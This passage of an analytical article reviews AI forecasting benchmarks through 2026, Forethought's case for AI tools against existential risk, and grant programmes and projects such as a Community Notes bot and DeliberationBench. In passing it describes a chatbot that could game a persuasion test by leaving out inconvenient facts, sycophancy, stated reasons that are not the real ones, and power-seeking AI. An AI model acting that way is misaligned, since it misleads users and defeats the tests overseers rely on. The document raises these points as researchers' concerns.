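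ForecastBench provided a much larger test. Its software collects questions from five databases and from four prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people estimate the chances of events such as elections. The database questions follow templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over a given period. In the first round, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters each answered some of a set of 200 questions.

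The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121. The best AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the public, but only when it could see the human crowd's forecasts on the market questions. Without those forecasts, the best model scored 0.136. Models that did better on a general test of chatbot quality also tended to forecast better (a correlation of 0.68), which fits Gooen's doubt that anyone can separate progress in forecasting from progress in AI generally.

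Metaculus compares people and bots more directly. Its "Pros", hand-picked human forecasters, answer the same questions as the bots during the same season, and Metaculus hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It then combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't determine which bots are picked. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 49% chance and the Pros gave it 60%.

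| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for the first year, even though AI companies released several generations of better models, but then the gap almost disappeared.

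### Since 2026, AI has been about level with the best people

As of December 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that will have a clear answer within a few months. They are probably ahead on questions drawn from databases and roughly level on one-off events. They have not yet shown that they can beat the prices in active betting markets.

The fairest evidence comes from Metaculus, because the Pros and bots there answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026 the Pros scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The bots did better than the Pros on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though with so few questions of each type this could easily be luck. Individual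 Pros still usually beat individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, but only four did in summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published 1 December).

The best AI systems on ForecastBench matched the superforecasters on database questions in May 2026. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. Harford gives the autumn scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

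Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that people were claiming parity from a leaderboard that covered only database questions, where AI has the greatest advantage. In April, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi's result in July largely answers that objection. Good Judgment's stronger objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions with newer models.

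The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It also can't show how well superforecasters would do today with AI research help. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to settle the matter. The Metaculus results support the same conclusion and don't have this problem.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with Preseen, but he warned that these contests were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

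Betting markets are harder to beat. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with each market question, so a forecaster can do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, including the superforecasters' median, with that price. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain, after allowing for the number tested. In the World Cup experiment, none of the four models had a better Brier score than the betting market either, and all four lost money when they bet against it.

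This matters for link 3, because a minister can already look up a market price for free. An AI forecaster is more useful where no market exists, but there is less evidence for those cases because developers test mostly on the kinds of questions found in markets and databases.

Specialised systems are still well ahead of plain models, which bears on link 2. Metaculus's own simple bots, which combine a standard model with a news search, finished first and second in the first two tournaments of 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that the choice of scaffold matters much more when everyone is using leading models. This is some evidence against applying the bitter lesson too quickly.

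Charities may not need to pay for the scaffolds, because the leaders on ForecastBench include xAI and Google DeepMind, which have plenty of money. Open Philanthropy's grants probably did more to show the public how good AI forecasters are than to improve them.

### Questions beyond the benchmarks

The results published so far come mostly from questions that were settled within about six months. ForecastBench also asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the first ten-year forecasts cannot be scored until 2034. Finnveden's argument depends on the chance of an AI takeover, a long-range question about something that has never happened. Accurate forecasts of next month's elections are only indirect evidence that a system can answer it.

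Conditional questions, such as what emissions will be if a carbon tax passes, are also unproven. The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

so a forecaster has to know how the two events are connected. AI was bad at this in 2024. When Karger and colleagues paired up questions and asked for the chance of each combination of answers, the best model scored 0.130. Superforecasters would have scored 0.076 even if they had treated every pair as unrelated. Small errors also grow when A is unlikely. If a tax has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that it passes and emissions fall is 4%, then the conditional probability is 40%. Someone who puts that 4% at 6% gets 60%.

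Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters in November 2026. The institute is working on a better test.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not help the minister. If governments pass carbon taxes mainly when emissions are already falling, "emissions will be lower if the tax passes" could be true even if the tax achieves nothing. Alexander suggests adding many other conditions to the forecast, so that the cases compared differ only in the tax. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI.

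Nobody has shown how well this works, because researchers can't rerun history. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Success there would be encouraging, although a game is much simpler than an economy.

Rare events raise a different problem, because mistakes about them barely affect the Brier score. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening this year and a forecaster says 0%, the mistake adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the expected score, by the formula above. The uncertainty in the superforecasters' 2024 score was fifty times as large, about 0.02 in either direction. A forecaster could therefore ignore every small chance of catastrophe and still rank near the top of the leaderboard.

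A good average can also hide poor results on particular topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly important areas. A system that only matches the crowd could share those biases.

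Good general forecasters have done badly at predicting progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer. AI forecasters have made the same mistake, according to Alexander. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous, hard mathematics questions, by the end of the year. By November it had solved one. This miss alone is weak evidence, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but most of the other misses Todd counted were also underestimates.

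## March 2025: the wider case for AI tools against existential risk

A government can see a danger coming and still fail because it can't agree with its rivals on a response or lacks the means to carry one out. Finnveden's 2024 case was mostly about seeing dangers. In March 2025 Forethought published a wider argument, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), which also covered agreeing on a response and carrying it out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt urged people who work on existential risk to identify the AI applications that would help most and get them built sooner. Lizka Vaintrob works at Forethought. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician turned futurist, worked on the paper with support from the Future of Life Foundation. In April, Vaintrob discussed the argument on Forethought's podcast with a colleague, Fin Moorhouse, who raised many of the obvious objections.

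### Three clusters of tools

The first cluster is epistemic applications, which help people understand a new danger and think of good responses. It includes forecasting systems, which have a use that the benchmarks don't test. Two rival governments might race ahead because each expects to win. If both trusted the same forecaster, they might come to expect the same outcome and have less reason to gamble. Another tool is a fact-checker that also rates sources. Vaintrob imagined one that grades pundits' statements and publishes their track records, so that fewer people trust unreliable pundits in a crisis. The cluster also includes AI for philosophy, which the authors hope could save humanity from catastrophic moral errors that are hard to notice. Ground truth is even scarcer in philosophy than in policy advice.

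Coordination-enabling applications are for groups whose members would all gain from an agreement but can't reach one. AI companies and countries might all prefer to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe, yet none wants to slow down alone. Automated negotiation could help them find terms. Formal negotiations usually get through only a few proposals, because each new draft means more research and meetings, and organisers often limit the number of parties to keep the process manageable. In Vaintrob's sketch, each party gives an AI delegate its priorities and limits on what the delegate may disclose. The delegates try out a huge number of packages, then bring back the most promising for people to accept or reject. Larger packages also become practical, so a party that loses on one issue can gain on another.

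Other agreements fail because neither side can check whether the other is cheating. For these the authors propose an AI arms inspector. Suppose a country promises not to use its computing power for a banned kind of AI training, but doesn't want to reveal where its data centre is or what else runs there. It could give the details to an AI system that its rival built and trusts. The system would report only whether the country was keeping its promise, and the two sides would then reset it to its state before it received the secrets. This would remove one reason for racing, the fear that the other side is secretly doing so. But the country would need proof that the reset worked, and its rival would need proof that the data was genuine. Vaintrob conceded that this still needed a lot of thought.

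Risk-targeted applications speed up work on one particular danger. The most ambitious is automated research into AI safety, which is meant to reduce the risk that people lose control of the world to power-seeking AI systems. The authors hope it could turn a problem that people have no time to solve into one that a company can solve by spending enough on computing. Another is pandemic monitoring, where AI could help stop someone from synthesising a dangerous virus or detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. Vaintrob jokingly called this the "cop-out" cluster, since it includes whatever danger somebody already works on. Because people already work on these dangers, those who build the tools have the practical advantage of knowing exactly who will use them.

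The authors chose the clusters because, to deal with a danger, people have to identify it, agree on a strategy and carry it out. They leave out tools with less direct benefits, such as AI that raises crop yields and so makes wars over food less likely. They don't estimate how much any tool would reduce any risk, and Vaintrob named better priorities among the tools as one of the main things still missing.

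### Why the order of arrival matters

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that general progress will make most of these tools possible and that companies will build many of them. They find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. Extra effort might speed up the most profitable or fashionable ones by only weeks or a few months. For tools that few customers would pay for, or that few people have thought of, they believe it could speed up development by many months or even years.

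When AI is improving quickly, its abilities can change greatly in a few months. Vaintrob gave the example of treaty-negotiation tools that will get their next big improvement in a month. If the negotiators are already in trouble, having that improvement now could matter a great deal.

A small gain can also change which of two technologies comes first. Suppose AI learns to do research on more powerful AI in June and research on AI safety in August. For two months, AI systems would grow more capable much faster than anyone could learn to control them. Bringing automated safety research forward by three months would make it ready in May instead. The authors note that coming first isn't quite enough, because people also need time to build on a new ability. For example, software that recognises a new virus can't protect anyone until hospitals send it samples.

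Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) extends this reasoning from single tools to society-wide changes. In one scenario, AI has modest effects until it starts to improve itself, and the world faces far superhuman systems with roughly today's institutions. In another, AI transforms the economy first. In the "epistemics first" scenario, AI changes how people find information and make decisions before the other changes arrive, so leaders understand those changes much better. Forethought thinks early investment might make the self-improvement scenario, which it regards as unusually dangerous, less likely. It is more confident that the order matters than about which order to expect, and it does not estimate how much effort would be enough to change the order. The "epistemics first" path could also go badly if people come to rely on assistants that mislead them.

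### How to speed up a chosen application

To build an AI application, developers turn a general model into a system that is good at one task, then into a product. People then have to start using it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt looked for steps in this process where a small group could speed up one application without speeding up the others. They set aside new learning algorithms and most work on model architecture, because improvements there help all applications at once.

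Their first lever is data, including ways of grading a model's work. To build an AI that warns people about bad decisions, somebody could collect a large set of mistakes that experts have identified. To help automate research in a field, researchers could save their working notes as well as their finished papers. A good test helps even more, since developers can train against it automatically and some will adopt it as a target. For forecasting, Vaintrob suggested records of obscure events, such as developments in a small town, because leakage is less likely. The authors warn that training towards one test can also improve a model's other abilities, and they say the ideal test for their purpose would do this as little as possible.

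The second lever is the work developers do after a model's main training, such as building a scaffold around it or training it further on one task. Vaintrob recalled that a study from about late 2023 by the research group Epoch AI found such additions could fairly easily match the gain from using 5 to 30 times as much computation in the original training.

The third is the allocation of computing power. Once AI does much of the research, whoever allocates computing power will largely decide which fields advance fastest. The authors want people to persuade company leaders and governments early, so that safety research and similar work are among the first to get a large share.

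The last lever covers obstacles outside the AI. Privacy rules may prevent a minister's office from using an existing product, so somebody could build a version that meets them. Developers could also make an interface easier to use or build a brand with a reputation for reliability. In the podcast, Vaintrob and Moorhouse added ways to create demand, including prizes, conferences and a promise to pay a developer whose fact-checker attracts enough users.

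The authors say that a group can generally pull these levers without anyone else's agreement. That is true of a dataset, which one team can collect and publish, but much less true of computing power, where the companies that own the chips have to agree, and of adoption, where the users do. Vaintrob worried about adoption throughout the podcast. Asked what people might regret in ten years, Vaintrob named slow-moving institutions, because building interest in a tool or changing how an organisation works takes so long.

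Acting alone has a further danger, known as the unilateralist's curse. If many groups can each build something, the group that most underestimates the harm will build it. For illustration, suppose ten groups consider a harmful tool and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

### What a few months are worth

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not quantify the value of a speed-up. The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how the parts of the argument combine.

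Suppose the world faces a 10% risk of catastrophe over the next 24 months, spread evenly at about 0.42 percentage points a month. A tool that would cut the monthly risk by a fifth is due at the end of that period, but a grant would make it arrive six months earlier. The risk during those six months would then be about 0.33 points a month, and the total would fall from 10% to about 9.5%.

That assumes people use the tool. If there is only one chance in five that they do, the expected gain is about 0.1 percentage points. The general formula is

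gain ≈ r × c × s × u

where r is the monthly risk, c is the fraction by which the tool cuts it, s is the counterfactual speed-up in months and u is the chance that people use the tool. Here that is 0.42 × 0.2 × 6 × 0.2 ≈ 0.1.

Now suppose a company would have released much the same tool a month later, so the project speeds it up by one month instead of six. The gain shrinks to about 0.017 percentage points, or one chance in 6,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that is still worth about 1.3 million lives on average, which is why people who take these risks seriously may be willing to pay for it. But the same stakes magnify any harm. If the project also helped AI companies move slightly faster, and so raised the total risk from 10% to 10.017%, that would cancel the gain, and nobody could measure an effect of that size in either direction.

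Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that even a brief speed-up may be vital if it comes at a crucial time. To test this, suppose half of the 10% risk in the example falls in three of the 24 months. A one-month speed-up in those three months is worth about 0.067 points, two-thirds as much as the six-month speed-up in the original example. In the other 21 months, it is worth less than 0.01. A funder who can't tell which months are dangerous can expect an average of 0.017 points, the same as before.

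So the reply works only if a speed-up is more likely than chance to fall in the dangerous months. It may be, because the new models that create a danger also make the tools against it possible, and the worst months could be the ones just after a major release. A group that already had its data, interface and users ready could then have a tool working within days. This favours preparation over products that depend on today's models.

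### Whether the market would do it anyway

Moorhouse raised the main objection with Vaintrob in two forms. A donor who funds a useful tool may only displace an investor who would have funded it anyway and will now put the money into something else. If the bitter lesson holds, the next general model will make the specialised tool pointless.

Vaintrob granted that both effects are real but thought they still allow a difference of months. In Vaintrob's view, models often have an ability for months before anyone turns it into something usable, because there are far more possible applications than people building them. A tool that becomes obsolete can also speed up its successor, for example by producing data for it. In the appendices, the authors conclude that a good dataset is usually a safer investment than a scaffold, which may be useless with the next model. They also recommend work that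 will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for living things to grow.

This reply is weaker for forecasting, because executives and politicians would all like better predictions and large companies are already building forecasters. Vaintrob's best candidates for funding are tools that benefit the public more than the buyer, or tools whose users, such as government officials, have little to spend on technology. An AI arms inspector is one example, since there is little market for it until countries have signed a treaty.

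On cybersecurity, Moorhouse expected AI companies to spend billions protecting themselves and thought a small group of donors could add little. Vaintrob disagreed, answering that governments and biotechnology companies still invest too little, but later listed cybersecurity, in notes on the transcript, among the areas where Vaintrob's thinking had since changed most.

### Planning for cheap AI labour

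The authors also advise people to plan for "abundant cognition", a time when AI can do large amounts of mental work at little cost. A charity with twenty staff picks strategies that twenty people can carry out. Vaintrob compared this to growing potatoes because land is scarce, when other crops would become worth growing if land were plentiful.

Some plans that would be absurd today may then become sensible. An organisation could have AI check every new piece of information against everything it believes and point out where its strategy needs rethinking. Negotiators could learn how each possible coalition would react to each possible treaty. In a pandemic, an app could give every person individual advice, such as to skip one crowded concert but keep the rest of the week's plans. Vaintrob wasn't especially keen on the app and offered it to show how strange useful ideas might look.

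The same reasoning implies that some current work isn't worth doing. Vaintrob compared it to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way. This is in tension with the call to build tools early, and the authors reconcile the two by judging each case. They think work should wait if the result will be easy to get later and nobody needs it before then. It should start now if the need comes first or if the work will take years however capable AI becomes. Winning the trust of a government department probably belongs in the second group.

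From this the authors concluded that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, and that the right share could later pass half. One reason is that many people can build different tools at the same time, while people working on policy often compete for the same few opportunities. Vaintrob called the 30% figure loose, and guessed that reaching it would take at least five times as many people as were then in the area. No calculation supports the figure, and it depends heavily on how large a speed-up is achievable.

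### Why not improve AI in general, or slow it down

Work on general AI capabilities would bring the dangers forward along with the tools, so the authors' case for specific applications depends on keeping the spillover into general capabilities small. They think it is small for automated negotiation, which is far from the main line of AI research. Success there might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from the main research.

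Automated safety research is harder to defend on these grounds. An AI that can design and run safety experiments can probably do the same for other AI research, and the authors accept in the appendices that automating one field may help to automate another. In such cases they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the better preparation that slower AI progress would have allowed. They don't estimate this trade-off for any application. Automated safety research, their most ambitious risk-targeted tool, may therefore have the largest uncounted downside.

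They prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones for two reasons. Speeding up good ones meets less opposition, since nearly everyone welcomes better medicine, while a ban on risky biology would also delay cures. It is also easier, because one team can make a breakthrough, but if one company gives up a profitable technology, another can take it over. Vaintrob pointed to climate policy, where support for clean energy has had a lot of success alongside taxes on pollution.

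AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* takes a broader view of slowing down. It includes researchers agreeing not to build certain systems until they are confident the systems are safe, and worry about very large models moving people and money to other projects. Neither needs a treaty, though others may still carry on. Delaying a danger by a month does as much to change whether the defence arrives first as speeding up the defence by a month. It also helps every defence at once, which a single tool can't do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that slowing down should be part of the approach, and in December 2025 Forethought suggested that preparing for a coordinated slowdown might be worth trying if the world is heading for a sudden leap in AI.

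### What the authors concede about harm

The paper's warnings about misuse mostly concern the coordination cluster. A small group that can coordinate unusually well might seize power and keep it. Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding, which could start a race to extort opponents. And people might commit themselves permanently to a choice before they are wise enough to make it.

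Moorhouse gave an example of the second danger. A country could connect a language model to the news and program it to retaliate automatically if a rival crossed some line. Rivals would believe the threat, since nobody would have to decide to carry it out. Vaintrob called such uses scary and noted that someone might trigger the response by tampering with the news.

The paper offers no method for telling in advance which coordination tools are safe to speed up, and Vaintrob listed their negative effects among the questions that needed more work. In a later Forethought podcast episode, *ai for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, discussed whether such tools are more likely to produce healthy cooperation or collusion. For example, two AI companies that could verify each other's promises might use the same software to slow down together or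 to fix their prices.

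## 2025: the fellowship and the call for proposals

In May 2025, two months after Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt urged people to start building, the Future of Life Foundation offered a paid summer fellowship, choosing people and letting them work out what to build. By November, Open Philanthropy, which was about to become Coefficient Giving, was inviting proposals for longer and much more expensive projects, and it wanted a plan and a budget first.

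A smaller programme makes very small grants for open-source AI. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, announced it with the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit academy for technologists interested in philosophy (FIRE, 2025).

| Programme | Typical award | Time allowed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning (Future of Life Foundation) | $25,000–$50,000 stipend | 12 weeks | A plan and a prototype |
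| AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning (Open Philanthropy) | $100,000–$1 million | 6 months to 2 years | The tool or research in the proposal |
| Truth-Seeking AI Grants (Cosmos and FIRE) | $1,000–$10,000 | 90 days | A working prototype |

One $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy would have covered the stipends of ten to twenty fellows, or at least fifty of the small grants.

### Paying people to find a project

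The Future of Life Foundation described its fellowship as something between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would first explore possible uses of AI and discuss them with experts in related fields, then write plans and build pilot versions. At the end, the foundation would invite potential funders, itself included, to see the results. It might then continue supporting some of the fellows or help them found organisations.

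The foundation's reasons were similar to Forethought's. It feared that leaders facing rapid change would misread the situation or fail to act together. It hoped that AI tools could ease races between rivals and stop small, well-organised groups from exploiting everybody else. It also thought that many people had not yet had the chance to take these possibilities seriously.

If that is right, the field is short of people with free time, and paying stipends makes sense. The fellowship can still succeed if the next general model makes a prototype pointless, because the fellow who built it may stay in the field and build a better one. The weak point is link 4 of the chain, where people with power start to use the tool. Twelve weeks is long enough to build a tool on top of a commercial model but far too short to persuade a government department to use it.

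### Three of the projects

One project writes Community Notes, the short corrections that X, formerly Twitter, attaches to misleading posts. Users write the notes and vote on which ones everybody sees. In July 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes too, though only people vote. *World's First AI Community Note*, a blog post by Nathan Young (nathanpmyoung), describes a bot that wrote the first AI note that voters approved.

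When enough users ask for a note on a post, X may send it to the bot. Perplexity, an AI search service, finds relevant articles and summarises them with citations. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, then drafts a note of under 280 characters with a link. Because language models often invent web addresses, the model must then open the link and check that the page supports the note. Final filters remove notes on jokes, notes that mostly agree with the post, and notes that merely say something didn't happen.

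Young added that last filter because the bot tended to deny claims after seeing only a few search results. For example, when there were rumours in August 2025 that President Trump had died, a bad note would have called them false. Young wanted the bot to write only that Reuters had reported Trump golfing on 29 August, and to let readers draw the conclusion. FutureSearch's agents had the same problem when they tried to confirm that obscure events had not happened.

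People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Young called the bot mediocre, and X was sending it only a small share of eligible posts. Young also doubted that the team would have done the work without money from the foundation and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That may well be true, but link 2 concerns whether X would have had AI-written notes without Young's bot. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight anonymous AI writers produced half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. So many others arrived within a year that the grant can hardly have brought AI notes forward by more than a few weeks.

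Deep Future, a program by the software developer Gordon Brander, automates scenario planning, a method that military strategists developed during the Cold War for situations too uncertain to predict. Planners describe several possible futures and look for a strategy that would work in most of them. In Brander's example, somebody reads a news story about rare-earth minerals, starts the program, and about fifteen minutes later has an analysis of supply chains, possible futures and early warning signs. Brander estimates in *Deep Future*, a post in his newsletter Squishy Computer, that people would need several days.

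The program starts by fixing a question and a time frame. It then searches for forces already causing change, such as an ageing population or a new technology, and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. It builds scenarios from the forces that rank high on both, often by crossing two of them. With rare earths, these might be whether China restricts exports and whether manufacturers find substitutes, which gives four futures. Finally, it lists signs that would show which future is arriving and looks for strategies that work across them.

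Brander admitted that the early results were not as good as an experienced facilitator's, but argued that speed partly makes up for this, because people could plan for many more questions and an agent can watch for warning signs day and night. However, nobody can score the output. A scenario is not a prediction, so it can't be wrong in the way that a 90% forecast can, and a plausible but useless analysis looks much like a good one. Sourbut, who works on these tools at the foundation, has made a similar point about foresight in general, and warns that language models applied naively will at best reinforce what planners already assume.

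The third project is a test that takes up a question Finnveden had left open, namely how to tell good influence from bad when a chatbot changes someone's mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses as its standard the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then ask for their views again. People who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

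The team recruited 4,088 Americans and gave each a topic from four earlier polls, such as ranked-choice voting, carbon emissions or how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters of them discussed the topic with one of six leading chatbots, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. Everyone rated a set of policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the chat. The team compared the average change in ratings for each of 65 proposals with the change in the original poll.

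On average, the chatbots moved opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. The link was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but the travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, by 0.31 points in the original polls, but the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). This may be because each participant talked to a machine alone and never met anyone who disagreed.

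The researchers say that AI developers should not use the test as a training target, because two processes can move opinion equally far in the same direction for different reasons. A company could train its chatbot to reproduce the polls' results by leaving out inconvenient facts, and the chatbot would still get a perfect score. The standard also depends on the briefing material being balanced. If the organisers' idea of balance leans the same way as the chatbots, the test will count a shared bias as good influence.

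### What remained in 2026

All three projects continued in some form after the summer. Hewitt and colleagues published their results in March 2026. Squishy Computer's *deep future on the orthogonal bet* shows Brander still developing Deep Future, now as an "AI scenario engine" for testing strategies against simulated futures. Young hoped to found an organisation to improve the note writer and persuade other social networks to adopt the Community Notes system.

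In 2026 a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the foundation planned more fellowships. The respondent said this was uncertain, but that people were taking several of the 2025 projects further, several with the foundation's support. The reader also doubted that the public would trust tools built on commercial models, since half might see them as left-wing and half as right-wing even if they were perfectly fair. The reader wanted a separate model with all its training data open to inspection. The respondent conceded that trust might hold back some uses, and expected to find out partly by trying.

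The foundation meanwhile looked for other ways to bring people in. Sourbut mentors newcomers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and offers projects on collective fact-finding, negotiation and foresight. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, by Sourbut and Jacobson, announced a competition with about $200,000 in prizes for the best methods of using AI to build trustworthy collections of knowledge about real cases. Prizes range from $5,000 to $50,000, and the largest equals the highest fellowship stipend. Unlike fellows, entrants are paid only for finished work, so they must first find the time to do it.

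### The call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's call had two parts. "AI for forecasting" covered tools that make judgmental forecasts more accurate or more useful. "AI for sound reasoning" covered research into when AI models reason well, and tools for particular jobs such as checking facts. With grants of $100,000 to $1 million each, the planned $8–10 million would have paid for between eight and a hundred projects. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was called by the time the call closed, was more confident in its forecasting ideas and expected to fund more projects there, though it warned that this might change. Open Philanthropy had promised to accept proposals until at least 30 January 2026, and the call closed a week after that.

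Forecasts had to be relevant as well as accurate. In Coefficient Giving's example, a candidate's chance of winning rises from 45% to 60%. The election matters a great deal, but the change gives most people no reason to act differently. Aguirre had complained of the same problem at Metaculus. Several of the tools on the list are therefore meant to connect forecasts to decisions.

A question decomposer splits a vague question into ones that somebody can forecast, as the AI adviser did for the minister with the carbon tax. A model builder writes the forecast as a small calculation. Suppose the tax raises the price of fuel by 20%, and drivers cut their fuel use by 0.2% to 0.5% for every 1% rise in price. Then fuel use falls by 4% to 10%. The minister can see that the answer depends mostly on how drivers respond, and can ask someone about that. A rationale writer explains the reasons for a forecast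 in words. Coefficient Giving thinks such explanations are necessary because a record of accuracy is often not enough to persuade a decision-maker.

The tools for sound reasoning include the fact-checkers and fact tracers from the first section, and tools that would apply the idea behind Community Notes outside social media. Argument analysers break a piece of writing into premises and conclusions and look for errors and inconsistencies. Some would also propose counterarguments or ways to strengthen the argument. Arbitrators help the two sides of a dispute communicate. One version reads a debate and suggests bets that the participants could make. If two economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, it might propose a bet on teenage employment in a particular city a year after a planned rise. This is a clever way around the shortage of ground truth, because the bet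 can be scored even if nobody can settle the wider dispute. It works only for the parts of a disagreement that lead to predictions that can be checked soon enough.

### The qualities to measure

Coefficient Giving also wanted researchers to measure how well AI models reason, and listed the qualities it had in mind.

Truthfulness includes spotting false claims in a long text, even when the writer is trying to mislead. It also includes informativeness, meaning how much better informed people are after talking to a model. Measuring informativeness requires experiments with human participants, much like *DeliberationBench*.

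Researchers can check a model's calibration as they would a human forecaster's, but calibration alone is a poor target. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 30 turn out "yes". One model says 30% every time. Another says 60% for 40 of the questions, of which 24 turn out "yes", and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, and only the second is any use. The Brier score separates the two qualities:

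Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of questions that turn out "yes", and discrimination measures how well the forecasts tell likely events from unlikely ones. Both models have a calibration error of zero. With b at 0.3, the last term is 0.21 for both. The first model also has zero discrimination, so it scores 0.21. The second has a discrimination of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, so it scores 0.15. If researchers published only calibration error, a company could reach the top of the table with a model that forecasts 0.3 for every question.

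Coefficient Giving classes calibration as meta-reasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. The same group includes a model's ability to explain its answers correctly. Suppose a model advises against approving a drug and gives the trial's small size as its reason. The tester changes the trial to a large one and asks again. If the model still advises against approval, the stated reason was probably not the real one. This matters for rationale writers, since a persuasive explanation unrelated to the forecast would be worse than none.

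A consistent model should give the same answer whoever asks and however they word the question. It should also obey the laws of probability. If it puts the chance that a government falls at 20%, it can't put the chance that the government falls and the opposition wins the next election at 30%. And it shouldn't flatter users by agreeing with them or praising them, which researchers call sycophancy. The last quality on the list is skill in debate, which includes changing its view for good reasons and fairly stating a position it doesn't hold.

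### Selection

Coefficient Giving judged each proposal on how likely it was to succeed and how much it would improve high-stakes decisions if it did. A realistic budget, relevant expertise and earlier success with similar methods counted towards the likelihood of success. To show the potential improvement, applicants had to explain how the project would help and how it differed from current practice. Companies and individuals could apply, but Coefficient Giving held them to a higher standard than non-profits.

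Two further criteria were evidence of demand from people who make high-stakes decisions (or experience of working with them) and a focus on global catastrophic risks such as pandemics or disasters caused by AI. Coefficient Giving said these were the two an applicant could most easily do without. It relaxed the focus on catastrophe on the grounds that good reasoning is much the same everywhere and that the best applicants might come from weather forecasting or running a wiki. That is reasonable, but it is harder to see why evidence of demand should be so dispensable, since it is the best sign an applicant can offer that link 4 will hold.

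The criteria also addressed link 2 only loosely. Applicants had to say why their approach was better than the current industry standard, but a tool can easily beat that standard and still be no better than a general model released halfway through a two-year grant.

### What companies would do anyway

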